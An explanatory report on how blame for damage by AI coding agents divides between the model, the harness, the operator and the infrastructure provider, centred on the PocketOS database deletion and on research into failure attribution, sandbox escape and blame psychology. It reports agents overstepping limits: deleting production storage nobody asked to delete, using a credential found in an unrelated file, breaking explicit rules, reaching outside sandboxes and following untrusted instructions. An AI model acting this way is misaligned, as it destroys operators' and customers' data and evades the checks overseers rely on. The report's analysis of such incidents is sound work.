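# Whether users blame the model or the deployment when AI agents cause damage

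## The parts of an AI agent's setup, and one deleted database

An AI agent is a trained AI model with tools that let it act. It can run commands on a computer, edit files or send requests to other services, and it chooses each step based on the last result. Many companies use agents to write and maintain software, which can give the agents access to live systems and customer records. When an agent deletes a database or breaks a service, the people affected could blame the model for choosing badly, the software that runs it for allowing a dangerous command, or whoever may have given the agent access it never needed. Their judgment can affect whether they switch products or restrict the agent's access.

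### Who controls what

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model is the trained system that determines what the agent does next, such as a version of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Through training, its developer shapes its knowledge and how readily it pauses for confirmation before a risky step.

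The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails the model works under. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, uses it more broadly for everything that turns a model's output into action, including tool calls, memory and approval prompts. The broader sense fits a product like Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, writes the agent's built-in instructions and designs the approval prompts, while the customer can choose which company's model the agent uses.

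The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and decides what it may access. Operators choose the configuration, which includes three things that matter a great deal when something goes wrong:

- Permissions are the rules on what the agent may do freely, what it may do only after a person approves, and what it may not do at all.
- Credentials are the passwords and keys with which software proves its right to use a service. One common kind is the API token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. (An API is the interface through which programs, as opposed to people, give a service its orders.)
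- Backups are copies of data. They help only if whatever destroys the original cannot reach them as well.

The infrastructure provider rents out the servers and databases. It decides what an access token can do and whether a deletion takes effect immediately. The harness, configuration and infrastructure together make up the deployment, which is everything around the model.

For several of these parts, no single party has full control. A provider decides which kinds of token exist, but the operator picks one and decides where to keep it. A tool vendor builds the approval prompt, but the operator can switch it off. Anthropic warns that a well-trained model can still go wrong because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Anthropic sells models and so has an interest in that view, but Liu, who has no model to sell, also holds that institutions should evaluate the model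 and harness as a pair. How much each contributes to damage has to be measured, but the overlap in control is enough to make blame arguable, as one well-documented case shows.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened. PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it rented its infrastructure from Railway, a cloud provider.

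On the Friday afternoon, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a practice copy of the system where mistakes should not reach customers. It found a credential that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers, though nobody had asked for a deletion. It used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API, including deletion, which Crane says he did not know.

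The agent then sent Railway one request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so the API carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one customers depended on, and deleting it also deleted the database's backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

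Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovered the data within 30 minutes of learning about the deletion. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, attributes the recovery in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* to separate disaster backups that Railway keeps offsite, and writes that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

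Crane wrote his post before the recovery, and some later accounts leave the recovery out. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, says PocketOS ended up with the three-month-old backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes what appears to be the same case and says the backups were permanently lost. Crane and Railway both contradict that. Leib says Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, while Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, says he confirmed it on the Monday. More important for assigning fault, Leib at one point calls Cursor Railway's product, which would merge two of the parties whose shares of the blame are in dispute.

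### Where the chain could have broken

At least one party had the means to interrupt the accident at every stage.

| What happened | Who could have stopped it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix a credential error by deleting storage | Anthropic, Anysphere | Training or built-in instructions that reliably make the agent stop and ask |
| The agent ran the deletion command with nobody checking it | Anysphere, PocketOS | Human approval for commands that reach outside services |
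| A working token lay in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach |
| A token for web domains could also delete storage | Railway | Tokens that cover one kind of operation |
| The API deleted the volume at once | Railway | The 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had |
| The volume's backups disappeared along with it | Railway, PocketOS | A delay on deleting backups; a recent copy with another provider |
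| Recovery took until after the weekend had begun | Railway | Faster handling of the support request |

Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some covering a single project or environment, though he conceded that Railway's steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to end up with. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the programming-mishaps site The Daily WTF, reports a test in which even the narrowest Railway token could do anything within its one environment. So if PocketOS needed the token for domains in production, the narrowest one available could still have deleted production storage. Choosing a narrower token might not have saved the database, but keeping the token away from the agent would have.

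Cursor's share of the blame is harder to determine. Crane points to documentation in which Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. The Daily WTF's writer reads the same documentation as promising less. On that reading, Cursor asks a person to approve each action taken through a connection to an outside service, unless the customer has waived approval, and the writer assumes PocketOS had waived it. But the agent sent its request from an ordinary command line, not through such a connection, and Crane does not say how PocketOS had set approvals for command-line actions. A fair division of blame between the two companies would depend on whether Cursor's safeguard failed or PocketOS had switched it off.

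The agent also had written rules. The one it quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's instructions as an explicit ban on touching production. The quoted rule is not that explicit, though a person would probably extend it to deleting a database. The paper's main point, that an instruction does not limit an agent that still has the means to disobey it, holds despite this error. The paper gives PocketOS's setup the lowest possible score for enforceable limits.

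### Cause, blame and payment

Arguments about the case tend to run together three questions: what caused the damage, who is to blame for it, and who must pay.

A but-for cause is a factor without which the damage would not have happened. The PocketOS deletion had several, since the database would have survived without any one of the agent's choice, the token in the file or the token's excessive power. The but-for test identifies causes without ranking them, and its results depend on which damage is being explained. A recent backup elsewhere would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have spared the rental firms most of Saturday's disruption. A quicker answer from Railway might have done the same. Sarah Bedell, who works in marketing there, told Chandler that much of the delay came from a support engineer who believed that somebody was already handling the request. If restoring the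 data took half an hour, that misunderstanding caused a large part of the disruption.

Blaming someone or something means judging them at fault, which requires a view of what they should have done, not just what they caused. Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup-architecture failure. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they were part of the platform's design and exposed every customer with live data on it. He did not list his own company. Despite the title of his post, he hardly blamed the model either. He stressed that he had paid for the best model on the market, to head off the reply that a better one would not have done this, and he left the model's responsibility for a later article.

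Railway's own position changed. Cooper first said publicly that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". By the following Wednesday, he was describing the agent to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token, which treats the agent as PocketOS's responsibility. In the same week, Railway changed its API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours. Making that change was consistent with placing much of the fault elsewhere, because a company can remove one cause of the damage without accepting the blame.

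The Daily WTF called the incident "also a PocketOS failure". The company had left a powerful key unsecured and had not taken in Railway's warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It had also given an agent little supervision, even though Crane himself could list earlier accidents with Cursor. The writer also criticised the three-month-old backup, which showed that PocketOS had once kept copies outside Railway's volumes and then stopped. That criticism is the hardest to answer, because a company needs independent backups whether or not it uses AI. The writer also faulted Railway for its coarse tokens and for deleting backups along with the volume, but had less sympathy for Crane's demand that the API ask for confirmation, because in the writer's experience most cloud providers treat a valid credential as sufficient proof that the caller intends the request. The writer dismissed the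 agent's written "confession", which Crane relied on heavily, as plausible text that explained nothing.

Law and contract determine who must pay, and the answer can differ from the other two answers. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, records that Cursor's terms of June 2025 made users bear all risks of relying on its AI suggestions. If a court upheld such a clause, Cursor could be largely at fault and still owe nothing. PocketOS might owe compensation to rental firms that blame Railway, depending on what its service agreements promised them. Leung and colleagues point out that an insurer that has paid a claim may pursue the vendors for the money, but its chances depend on the liability caps in the vendors' contracts and on whether the vendors hand over the records needed to show what the agent did. Crane had contacted lawyers before he posted.

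### Operators and onlookers

Crane was an operator, so he knew things about the setup that no outsider could. He was also writing during an outage, with angry customers and a possible legal claim, which gave him strong reason to blame his suppliers. An onlooker is someone who judges an incident without having set up the agent or suffered the loss. The writer at The Daily WTF was an onlooker who had less at stake than Crane but also less information, and had to guess at PocketOS's approval settings. Railway's staff were neither operators nor onlookers, since their own product was in question.

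Most people who form a view of such an incident are onlookers, and they may get few details. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an intergovernmental monitor of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and mentions neither the token nor Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions both, but its automatic classification lists the main cause as "AI". Much of the research on blame for AI also measures onlookers' views, usually by asking about invented cases. Onlookers can affect a vendor's reputation, but they can't revoke a token or cancel a subscription as the operator can.

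Crane urged his readers to reconsider Railway. Although he had thought PocketOS was protected, he told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day. In another case that Chandler describes, Alexey Grigorev's Claude Code agent deleted the production database of his teaching site. Grigorev put his own over-reliance on the agent at the top of his lessons. He added backups and deletion protection, and none of his preventive measures changed the agent itself. The two men had much the same accident but focused on different causes. Their cases raise the questions of why an operator focuses on one cause over another, whether it was the actual cause, and what the operator then changes.

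## How much the model and the setup each contribute to damage

Blaming the model for a deleted database implies that another model in the same setup would have been much less likely to delete it, while blaming the setup implies that the data would have survived with the same model but different permissions or backups. Checking either claim requires estimating how the chance of damage changes when only one part changes.

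### Three chances multiplied together

An agent causes lasting loss only if it attempts a destructive action, its permissions let the action run, and nobody can undo the result. The chance of lasting loss on a given task is therefore a product:

chance of lasting loss = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt runs × chance that it cannot be undone

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened. For example, the chance that an attempt runs covers only cases where the agent makes an attempt. The formula therefore follows from the rules of probability, even if the three steps aren't independent.

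The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Attempt | Runs | Cannot be undone | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| A model half as likely to make the attempt | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| A narrower credential | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

In this example, the better model halves the risk, while the narrower credential cuts it to a tenth. This difference comes from the numbers chosen. A model that made attempts one-twentieth as often would have reduced the risk more than the credential did. Halving any of the three chances halves the risk, so their importance in practice depends on how far an operator can reduce each one.

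The chance of an attempt depends on the model, the operator's instructions, what the tools show the agent, and what the agent happens to find, such as a working token. The other two chances depend mostly on the deployment. In the PocketOS case, the first two steps happened, and only Railway's offsite copies kept the loss from being permanent.

The formula leaves out the size of the loss, which also matters. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic writes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic also found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so requiring approval may stop fewer actions than an operator expects. Most of the requested actions were presumably harmless,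 though, so the figure does not show how often people approve a destructive command.

### Why causes have no fixed percentages

Suppose a deletion required both the model's choice and an overly broad credential. Changing either one would have prevented all of the damage, so by that measure each accounts for 100% of it, and the two shares add up to 200%.

Assigning 50% to each makes the shares add up to 100%, but the model's share still depends on how much detail someone uses to describe the setup. If the agent found the credential in a file it should not have been able to read, that access is a third but-for cause, and an equal split now gives the model 33% for the same accident.

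A narrower question does have an answer: how much would the risk have fallen if one part had been different in a specified way? The difference has to be specified because "a different model" could be better or worse than the one the operator used.

### What 20,574 real sessions show

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software repositories, in which developers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to search the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass discarded claims that the log did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. GPT-5.4 then assigned each episode one or two causes, so the shares for all causes add up to slightly more than 100%.

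| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | 36.49% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% |
| Acting before gathering enough information | 11.11% |
| Going beyond the request | 9.47% |
| Losing earlier context | 4.30% |
| Letting a default override an explicit instruction | 2.44% |

The top line doesn't measure the model's share of the blame. The list has no category for excessive permissions, a missing approval step or a missing backup. Underspecified instructions come from the developer, but most of the other categories describe what the agent did without showing whether the model or the harness was responsible. For example, an agent might lose earlier context because the model overlooked it or because the harness dropped it.

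Causes were also hard to judge. Two experts who independently labelled 100 episodes agreed on the cause 65% of the time and on whether the problem had been resolved 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched the labels the experts eventually settled on in 72% of cases.

Serious damage was rare. In 90.50% of episodes, users lost only effort and trust, and only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. That count is rough, because GPT-5.4 matched the experts on severity only 64% of the time. In one of the 11, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer complained that this had destroyed existing user data. The assigned cause was an instruction-following failure. A block on deleting the account store might have prevented the loss, but the study had no way to record that.

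Tang and colleagues find failures through developers' complaints, so they miss damage that a developer repaired without comment or discovered after the session. Their logs come from people who made them public, so they leave out most company work. The study does not compare models. Most of the logs do not record which model the agent used, and in the rest, nearly all the responses came from Claude models.

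### Automated searches for the mistake

Other researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis, mostly for systems in which several agents share a task. Their methods search the transcript of a failed run for the earliest step whose error led to the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, which requires the exact step, from agent accuracy, which requires only that the right agent was acting at the chosen step. One agent may act many times in a run, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

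Early attempts to trace a failure to the agent and step responsible did poorly. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark and reported a best accuracy of 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. Methods have since improved. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposed a method that located the step more accurately than its rivals on both halves of Who&When. But every method in that comparison still found the step much harder to identify than the agent.

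The original benchmark relied on people to decide afterwards which step was to blame. Its successor, Who&When Pro, has a firmer basis. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 that then failed. Each inserted error is a but-for cause of the failure, because the run had succeeded without it. It may not be the only cause, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures have several acceptable answers as to which step was to blame.

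Even with perfect step accuracy, an operator would not know how much the model and the setup each contributed to the damage. If the step that caused the damage was a deletion command, the operator would still not know whether another model would have sent it, or whether the agent should have been able to send it.

### Replaying a failure with one part changed

Controlled replay tests how much the model and the setup each contributed to a failure. An investigator recreates the situation before the failure, changes only the model, the instructions or the harness, and runs the agent again. A model's output can vary between runs, so each version needs several runs. If the failure persists with a different model but stops once someone repairs a tool, the tool is the better thing to fix.

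Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe using this method on customer-service agents at Keeta, a food-delivery business. Where they can, they vary the model, the instructions and the tools or harness independently. Before attributing an error to the model, they look for evidence that it recurs in the same context with working tools. If they can't isolate the cause, they record it as "multi-cause or unknown". They are cautious because they retrain the model on its own errors and don't want to teach it to work around a broken tool.

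Outsiders rarely have the logs needed to replay a public incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline as 108 tests. Each test imitates the reported situation, and nearly all have a control version designed to remove only the hazard blamed in the report. One is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In the rebuilt version, running the project's software tests wipes the live database, while in the control the same software tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs.

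Across all the tests, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of runs without it. This gap is partly built in, because the researchers designed the controls so that even a reckless agent should do no harm in them. The rate with the hazard is more informative, because the models avoided harm in at least two-thirds of those runs, which shows that the hazard did not make damage inevitable and that the model's behavior also mattered.

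Wang and colleagues then looked for causes within individual runs. They stopped 208 harmful runs just before the harmful step and had the same model choose that step again several times with one thing changed, such as removing the user's request for the step or adding a warning about its consequences. In 118 runs, at least one such change cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 62 of those, two or more different changes each did so, which makes it arbitrary to pick a single cause.

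### Different models in the same setup

Comparing models fairly requires giving them the same tasks, tools and permissions. Anthropic does this with its own models in a test called Siren, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Each model gets routine tasks in a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The sandbox is deliberately weak, and something outside it would help the agent finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

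*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for its November 2026 release. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. If destructive attempts followed the same pattern and the rest of the formula stayed fixed, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 would cut the chance of lasting loss by about 92%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.2 would barely change it, so whether a different model would have helped can depend on which of the company's models was in use.

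These percentages do not transfer directly to ordinary work. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, and using a file from outside a sandbox is different from destroying a file. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Models from different developers also differ in how often they request unsafe actions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares eight models under the same conditions. When something persistently blocked the task, the rate of detected requests for unsafe actions ranged from zero for two Qwen models to 18% for a Gemini Flash model. The rate includes requests that were refused, so it indicates how likely a model is to attempt an unsafe action, not how much damage results.

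In the rebuilt incidents, the gap between models depends on the kind of mistake. The table shows how often each model caused harm in runs that included the hazard, for all 108 tests and for four of the causes that Wang and colleagues distinguish.

| Cause | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
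| Acting on the wrong target | 18% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| High-impact action with no check on it | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |
| Following untrusted instructions, such as text on a web page | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Breaking an explicit rule from the user | 23% | 30% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The most common cause among the 72 incidents that did real-world harm was acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy. The five models performed almost the same on that mistake, so a user who switched between them after such an accident would have little reason to expect a better result. The choice of model mattered much more for handling untrusted instructions and explicit rules, although the figures on rules come from only eight tests.

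The setup is especially hard to blame for 42 of the 208 harmful runs. In these, the model kept repeating the harmful step, and none of the changes halved the harm, not even a warning placed right before the step. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of the 42, and GPT-5.6-luna for none.

Wang and colleagues also calculate that differences between the rebuilt incidents explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain 2%. These percentages depend on the sample, which consisted of 108 very different situations and five models with fairly similar overall records. Adding a model with a much higher harm rate would raise the 2% without changing the cause of any accident, so the 2% does not measure the models' share of the blame.

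### The same model in different harnesses

The reverse experiment keeps the model and changes the harness, the software around it. For *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios with harmless requests that an agent could take too far. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains the only copy of some live credentials. They ran three models in each of four harnesses and measured how often the agent overstepped.

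| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues attribute to OpenHands asking before it continues. This caution did not obviously reduce task completion, since OpenHands also had the highest completion rate, though its figures exclude runs that timed out. The ranking of the models also changes with the harness. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of the three in Claude Code and narrowly the best in Codex CLI, so a model's record in one product is a weak guide to its behaviour in another.

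Overstepping here includes reading sensitive files as well as deleting things, so these are not rates of data loss. The automatic scoring was also somewhat harsh. In a sample of 50 runs, a human reviewer agreed with about three-quarters of the violations it flagged.

In a smaller comparison, Wang and colleagues found that the harness made almost no difference. On ten rebuilt incidents involving destructive actions, Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 3 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 4 of 30 in the researchers' own simple harness. But they had turned off Claude Code's approval prompts. The two results are consistent if the most important feature of a harness is whether it requires approval before the model acts.

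Instructions and warnings also change what the same model does. When Qu and colleagues removed the passage in the prompt stating what the user had authorised, the rate of overstepping in Claude Code rose by 12 to 17 percentage points across the three models. They measured this in 76 hand-picked scenarios. On a broader set, which they tested with only one of the models, the increase was 2.6 points. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple changes at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made Claude models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often.

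How much a change in the setup helps can depend on the model. Wang and colleagues reran the incidents that each model repeated most reliably, and after every tool output they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence. With that note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs, but some of the other models still did so in up to 62% of runs. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, every model caused harm in at least 83% of runs.

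When the parts interact like this, there is no unique way to divide responsibility between them, even with complete data. The lowest rate Qu and colleagues measured was 0.2%, for MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenHands, and the highest was 27.7%, for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Changing the model first adds 0.9 points and changing the harness then adds 26.6, so the model accounts for 3% of the 27.5-point increase. Changing the harness first adds 11.6 points and changing the model then adds 15.9, so the model accounts for 58%. Averaging the two orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory, puts the model's share at 31%. This rule divides the increase consistently, but there is no reason in the experiment itself to prefer it.

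## How onlookers divide blame between the user, the AI and its developer

Onlookers can rarely replay an AI agent's failure, so they must use a short description to work out what caused it and who is to blame. Two psychological theories that long predate AI agents fit these incidents well. One explains how people settle on a cause, and the other explains how they get from a cause to blame.

### Finding a cause by comparison

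Suppose an agent deletes one company's database, while the same product works without trouble at other companies. According to the psychologist Harold Kelley's covariation model, people might explain this difference by looking for a factor that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. Kelley brought together his work on the model in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973).

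In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested the theory with events such as "John laughs at the comedian". Three kinds of information help to explain why John laughs. Consensus is high if nearly everyone laughs at this comedian. Distinctiveness is high if John laughs at hardly any other comedian. Consistency is high if John has nearly always laughed at this comedian. In the case of the deleted database, the AI model corresponds to John and the company's setup corresponds to the comedian.

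| Information | Question about the deletion | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Do other models also delete the database in this setup? | Runs of other models with the same task and permissions |
| Distinctiveness | Does this model leave databases alone in other setups? | Other companies' records, including uneventful sessions |
| Consistency | Does this model do it repeatedly in this setup? | Repeated runs in a copy of the setup |

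If all three answers are yes, the setup is the likely cause. If this model deletes databases everywhere and other models don't, the likely cause is the model. In the example, distinctiveness is high, which points towards the setup. But if other models leave the database alone in the same setup, the cause is the combination of this model with this setup. If the deletion never happens again under the same conditions, it probably depended on something temporary, such as an odd error message that day.

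McArthur's participants, 87 male Yale undergraduates, mostly reasoned this way. When the information pointed to the person, they blamed something about the person in 86% of cases, compared with 24% when they had no such information. When it pointed to the stimulus (the comedian, in John's case), they chose the stimulus in 61% of cases, compared with 18% without it. Consensus had the weakest effect on how often they chose the person. If people judge AI the same way, hearing that other models made the same mistake would do less to clear a model than hearing that it behaves well elsewhere.

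An operator rarely has any of this information. Most have run only one model in one setup, and none would want to repeat the deletion to see whether it happens again. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of harm are scattered across cloud providers, software developers and partner companies, so no single party sees them all. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that to identify the cause of an agent's failure, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning. They also record harms and near misses but not sessions without incident, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a model fails.

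Even a good comparison between companies can't separate the effects of staff, tasks and permissions, because all three can differ from one company to the next. If failure rates vary by company, the cause could be a vague instruction or a credential that grants too much access.

People still reach conclusions when information is missing. McArthur gave some participants only brief descriptions of events, some as mundane as "Ralph trips over Joan's feet while dancing". For four such mundane events, participants attributed what happened to the person 35 times and to the stimulus 3 times. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a general tendency to infer lasting traits from behaviour that the situation fully explains. An onlooker who extends this tendency to AI would read a short report of a deletion and conclude that the model is reckless. They could just as easily conclude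 that the operator is careless, so the tendency gives clearer grounds for expecting onlookers to neglect the setup than for predicting whom they will blame.

Covariation is a better description of how people can identify causes than of how they usually do. McArthur noted that she gave participants the information, so her results don't show that they would have looked for it. Lamb and Lalljee call Kelley's account idealised and "extremely vague on crucial points". Kelley's account also explains only how people identify a cause, which may not be to blame.

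### From causing harm to deserving blame

The Path Model of Blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) set out in *A Theory of Blame*, covers the rest of the judgment. In its usual order, an onlooker:

1. notices an event that violates a norm;
2. decides whether some person or group caused it, without which there is nobody to blame;
3. decides whether they caused it intentionally;
4. if so, considers their reasons, and blames them less if the reasons justify the act;
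5. if not, considers whether they should have prevented it (obligation) and whether they could have (capacity).

Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm and having the means to stop it. People don't always work through the steps one at a time, because a single fact can settle several at once. Malle and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people blame intentional harm more than accidental harm, and foreseeable accidents more than unforeseeable ones. There is less evidence on obligation, because most experiments use stories in which the duty is obvious. This makes them less useful for understanding agent incidents, where the parties often argue about whose duty it was.

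The PocketOS deletion shows how much depends on the third step. The agent chose the deletion command to fix a credential error, so in a loose sense it deleted the volume on purpose, but nothing suggests that it was trying to destroy customer records. Onlookers who focus on the command will ask whether the agent had a good reason to run it, and its reason was poor. If they focus on the lost records instead, they will treat the event as an accident and ask who should have prevented it, which brings in Crane, Cursor's maker and Railway. When Crane said he didn't know what the token could do, he was denying that he had the capacity to prevent the deletion. The Daily WTF replied that he could have known about the backups, because Railway's documentation had warned him.

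According to Malle and colleagues, an appropriate target for blame must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. It is debatable whether AI systems can do this, but participants in experiments have still blamed them.

Other psychologists doubt that blame is this orderly. Alicke (2000) treats bias as central to everyday blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame and causal judgment influence each other. On that view, someone who already distrusts AI companies might see the AI as more of a cause because they want to blame it. The setting also affects blame. *A Theory of Blame* holds that people who voice blame owe others a justification, and *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* adds that the standard of evidence drops when critics are anonymous or online. Many onlookers learn about incidents such as a deleted database online.

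### One bank hack, told several ways

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies on how onlookers judge a user and an AI system that together cause harm. The participants were British and American adults from the online survey platform Prolific. Each read one version of an invented story in which hackers' methods cost a bank and its customers millions of dollars. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. Participants rated each party's blame separately, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

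In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning banks or crime. The AI decides on its own that hacking bank accounts is the best method, and does it. The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45. Their ratings for causing the losses were similar, at 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for Brown. Although Brown's request had triggered the hack, they put the chance that the losses would have happened without him at 38.3 out of 100, so many of them did not treat him as a strict but-for cause.

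Their written explanations suggest why they judged the AI more harshly. About 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned breaking a norm.

The second study split roughly 160 people between three versions of the story that differed in how much the AI decided for itself. In one, Brown orders the AI to break into accounts at the bank. In another, which repeats the basic story, the AI chooses the method. In the last, Brown only tells the AI that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI forms its own goal of gaining influence and hacks the bank to pay for it.

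| Version | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Brown's high rating in the first row is unsurprising, because in that version he is a criminal whom the story calls "malicious". The AI's rating is better evidence of how autonomy affects blame, because the AI carries out the same hack with the same losses in every version. Participants blamed it about 26 points less when it was following orders, though part of that drop could come from the contrast with a worse culprit. Letting the AI choose its own goal made no difference once it had chosen the crime, so blame depended on who picked the harmful method.

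Carro and Lagnado compare this with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which one person told another to do something harmful. Participants in that experiment saw the person who carried out the instruction as the main cause. When an AI carried out the instruction, participants saw the human who gave it as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado favour the explanation that a person can refuse an order, while people see an AI as having less freedom to do so.

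### Swapping the roles

These results could suggest that people are harsher on AI than on humans whenever the AI has a choice. To test that, the third study swapped the roles. The AI tells Brown either to hack the bank or just to make money quickly, and Brown does the hacking. The next table pairs these ratings with those from the second study, so each row compares a human and an AI doing the same thing.

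| What the party does | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out a hack on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Only asks for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses the hack and carries it out | 94 | 74 |

In every role, the human received 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI. Participants blamed the AI more than Brown in the basic story because the AI had done something worse, and they would have blamed a person in its place even more. The two columns come from separately recruited groups whose average ages differed by several years, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Some of the swapped stories are also strange, and participants may have found an AI that wants money for "its own political campaign" less believable than a greedy human.

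### Adding the developer

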